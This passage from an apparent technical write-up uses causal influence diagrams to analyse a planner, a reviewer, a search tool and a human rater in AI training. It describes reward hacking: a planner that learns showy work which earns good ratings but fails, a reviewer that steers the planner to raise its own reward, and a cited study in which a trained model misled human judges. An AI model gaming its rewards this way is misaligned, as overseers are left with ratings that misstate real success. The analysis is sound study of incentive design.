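A smaller change could have produced no response, as with the ice in the mouse example. For example, lowering only the rate for showy work, from 0.8 to 0.55, would have left the reviewer's best verdicts the same.

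Next, the experimenter disconnects the reviewer's reward from the human's rating by rewarding the reviewer in a random half of runs, whatever it decides, so no verdict has a higher expected reward than another. If the random rewards don't themselves change the reviewer's behaviour, it keeps its original pass rates of 0.7 and 0.4 under both sets of human rates. This shows that the human's rating affects the reviewer's pass rates only through its reward.

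The planner does sound work in both cut conditions, so success is 0.9. It does so only because the untrained reviewer happened to favor sound work, so this result is not a reason to reward a reviewer at random.

### The mechanism arrows and the two agents

The experimenter still has to confirm what each model pursues. Under the human rater's original rates, rewarding the reviewer for disagreeing with the human makes it pass sound work and reject showy work. If its reward is random, lowering the chance of reward from 70% to 20% does not change its verdicts. The arrow from the reward's mechanism to the reviewer's rule is therefore terminal.

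The same method works for the planner. If we fix the reviewer so that it passes only showy work, the planner switches to sound work when we reward it for rejections. If the reviewer instead passes a random half of all work, the planner has no reason to respond to the change in reward.

There are four arrows between mechanisms:

- H̃ → R̃, which is not terminal;
- Ũ_R → R̃, which is terminal;
- R̃ → P̃, which is not terminal;
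- Ũ_P → P̃, which is terminal.

Algorithm 3 derives the same four arrows from the game diagram. Algorithm 2 then identifies two agents, the planner with utility U_P and the reviewer with utility U_R, and marks S and H as chance nodes. No arrow leaves S̃, so neither model's behavior would change if showy work stopped succeeding.

The list would need a fifth arrow, P̃ → R̃, if the reviewer trained only on the planner's current output. Suppose both models have settled on showy work, the human's rates then change, and the models continue training. The reviewer learns to reject showy work, but it sees no sound work, so it never learns that the human would now approve of it. The planner gets no reward for either type and has no incentive to switch.

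An experimenter who saw this might wrongly conclude that the planner doesn't adapt. The outcome is possible if agents play ordinary best responses, the weaker assumption that Hammond and colleagues allow. Including both types of work in the reviewer's training data prevents the problem.

### The incentive that the one-agent diagram misses

In the diagram with the reviewer as a chance node, the planner is the only agent and U_P is the only utility. No path runs from P through H to U_P, so under the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the planner has no instrumental control incentive on the human's rating.

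Applying the definition numerically gives the same answer. The planner does sound work and passes 70% of the time. If the human rated that work as if it were showy, the chance of a good rating would rise from 45% to 80%, but the planner would still pass 70% of the time. Within a single run, the planner's reward doesn't depend on the rating.

With the reviewer's trained pass rates, the diagram would correctly predict showy work. It would still show no incentive on the rating, because the planner's work would pass every time, however the human rated it. A reader could therefore mistake the high ratings for a side effect of showy work.

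The experiment rules this out, since the planner's work reverses when the human's habits change. This dependence runs through H̃ → R̃ → P̃, which the game diagram doesn't show. The diagram also marks the reviewer as a chance node, although the reviewer's mechanism has incoming arrows, so it doesn't meet Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting the incentives inferred from it.

As with the actor and critic, marking the reviewer correctly still doesn't show the incentive. The planner's path to its reward is P → R → U_P and the reviewer's is R → U_R, and neither includes H. A coarser diagram that leaves out the reviewer and both rewards does show it. Only P → S and P → H remain, so P̃ responds directly to H̃, and stops responding if the human rates both types of work at the same rate. Here P is a decision and the human's rating is its utility.

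However, the coarse diagram is slightly too simple. If the human gave good ratings to 60% of sound work and 80% of showy work, a system that maximised ratings would do showy work. But in the detailed system, the reviewer would pass everything, so the planner would have no reason to prefer either type.

### Other ways to train the reviewer

A component's role as a reviewer doesn't determine its label. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes some verifiers that train on a fixed generator's outputs and others that develop together with the generator. If the planner were fixed, it would be the chance node and the reviewer would be the only agent.

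The reviewer can also be the fixed component. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model trains against a checker that never changes. An answer is correct only if every replacement is right, but the checker examines only the last pair, so it gives the same reward to correct answers and to wrong answers whose last pair is right. This checker is a chance node, but training against it can still lead the model to do bad work. The experiment measures correctness separately from the checker's reward, and a designer should do the same by recording S as well as R.

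Developers could also reward the reviewer for predicting true success instead of the human's rating. The reviewer would then pass sound work, which succeeds 90% of the time, and reject showy work, which fails 70% of the time, so the planner would do sound work. In the diagram, the arrow S̃ → R̃ would replace H̃ → R̃. *$V_1$* (2026) uses this kind of reward to train a verifier together with a generator that solves problems.

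It also warns that the generator may start producing empty solutions, because the verifier earns a high reward for recognising that they are wrong. The planner and reviewer could fail in a similar way. Suppose the human gives good ratings to 60% of sound work and 10% of showy work. The reviewer does best by passing sound work and rejecting showy work. The planner then does sound work, and the reviewer matches the human 60% of the time.

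But suppose the reviewer rejects all sound work and passes 1% of showy work. The planner now prefers showy work, because a 1% chance of passing is better than none. The reviewer's match rate rises to

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.892,

while success falls from 0.9 to 0.3. As with the critic that steers its actor, ordinary training doesn't reward this strategy. A reviewer that trained on a fixed mixture of work would have no reason to use it.

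### A search tool that learns from use

The planner sends the search tool the same query for every type of work. The tool returns either a technical report or a slide deck (T), and the planner either uses the result or ignores it (G). The planner tends to act as follows.

| Planner's work | Chance of using a technical report | Chance of using a slide deck |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 30% |
| Showy | 20% | 90% |

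The fixed index always returns a technical report. When the planner switches to showy work, it uses 20% of the results instead of 80%, but the index doesn't change. T and G are both chance nodes.

Now suppose the supplier trains the tool by trying different results and keeping the kind the planner uses most. While the planner does showy work, the tool learns to return slide decks. If the human's rates change to 0.9 and 0.2 and all three models retrain, the planner switches to sound work and the tool learns to return technical reports.

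To make the cut, the experimenter gives the planner a random result regardless of what the tool selects. The tool's choice no longer affects use, so the tool stops adapting to the planner's work. T is therefore a decision with G as its utility, and the system has a third agent. The new arrows are P̃ → T̃ and the terminal arrow G̃ → T̃. The other labels stay the same.

The human's habits can now affect the search results through the reviewer and the planner, even though the human never uses the tool. If the company replaced the planner with one that does only sound work, the tool would keep returning slide decks until it retrained, and the new planner would use only 30% of them.

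### A human who pays for failures

The original human has no stake in the outcome and rates work on first impressions. Telling them that showy work has started to fail more often doesn't change their ratings, so H is a chance node.

Suppose the company now releases everything the human rates well, whatever the reviewer's verdict. It pays the human 1 for each release and charges them 2 if the released work fails. If the human can tell sound work from showy work, a good rating earns them an average of 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 for sound work and 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4 for showy work. A poor rating earns nothing. The human therefore approves all sound work and no showy work. After retraining, the reviewer does the same, the planner does sound work and the probability of success is 0.9.

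H is now a decision, so the diagram needs a new utility node, U_H, with arrows from H and S. The new mechanism arrows are S̃ → H̃ and the terminal arrow Ũ_H → H̃. True success can now affect the planner through the chain S̃ → H̃ → R̃ → P̃. If the two types of work swapped success rates, the human, the reviewer and the planner would all reverse their choices. If someone else decided at random which work to release, the human's ratings would no longer affect the human's pay, so the human would have no reason to respond to the swap.

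If the charge is below about 1.43, the human does best by approving everything, and if it is above 10, by approving nothing. In both cases, the reviewer learns to treat the two types alike, and the planner has no reason to choose sound work.

Paying the human doesn't help if they can't tell which work is sound. With a charge of 2, they would approve everything if more than a third of the work was sound and nothing if less than a third was. Either way, the planner again has no reason to choose sound work.

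In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people who judged a model's answers to questions earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Their error rate still rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after the model was trained against one of the two reward models. The payment may have made people try harder, but it didn't stop the model's answers from misleading them.

### What each wrong label hides

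| Wrong label | Failure it hides | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer as chance, although it trains on the human's ratings | The planner turns to showy work, and success falls from 0.9 to 0.3 | The reviewer's verdicts reverse when the human's rates change, but not when its reward is random |
| Reviewer as a decision, although its rule is fixed | The human's ratings improve, but the reviewer continues to pass the same flawed work | The reviewer's pass rates stay the same after the human's rates change and the planner retrains |
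| Planner as chance | Developers tune the reviewer on a fixed mixture of work, and the planner then changes the mixture | The planner's work reverses when it earns reward for rejections |
| True success as the planner's utility | The planner continues to do showy work even if that work never succeeds | The success rate of showy work drops from 0.3 to 0, and the planner doesn't respond |
| Human's rating as the reviewer's utility | A fault in the software that turns ratings into rewards changes what the reviewer learns | The reviewer ignores the human's rates when its reward doesn't depend on them |
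| Planner and reviewer as one agent | Developers retrain only one model after the human's rates change, and success stays at 0.3 | Retraining either model alone gives a different result from retraining both |
| Search tool as chance, although it learns from use | Technical reports disappear from the search results when the planner turns to showy work | The results change with the planner's work, but not when the planner receives random results |
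| Search tool as a decision, although its index is fixed | The designer expects the tool to adapt to a new planner, and it never does | The tool returns the same results whichever ones the planner uses |
| Human as chance, although they pay for failures | A higher charge makes the human reject everything, and the planner loses its reason to do sound work | The ratings change with the charge, but not when someone else decides what to release |
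| Human as a decision, although they bear no loss | The designer relies on the human to mark down work that fails, and success stays at 0.3 | The rates stay at 0.45 and 0.8 after the human learns that showy work fails more often |
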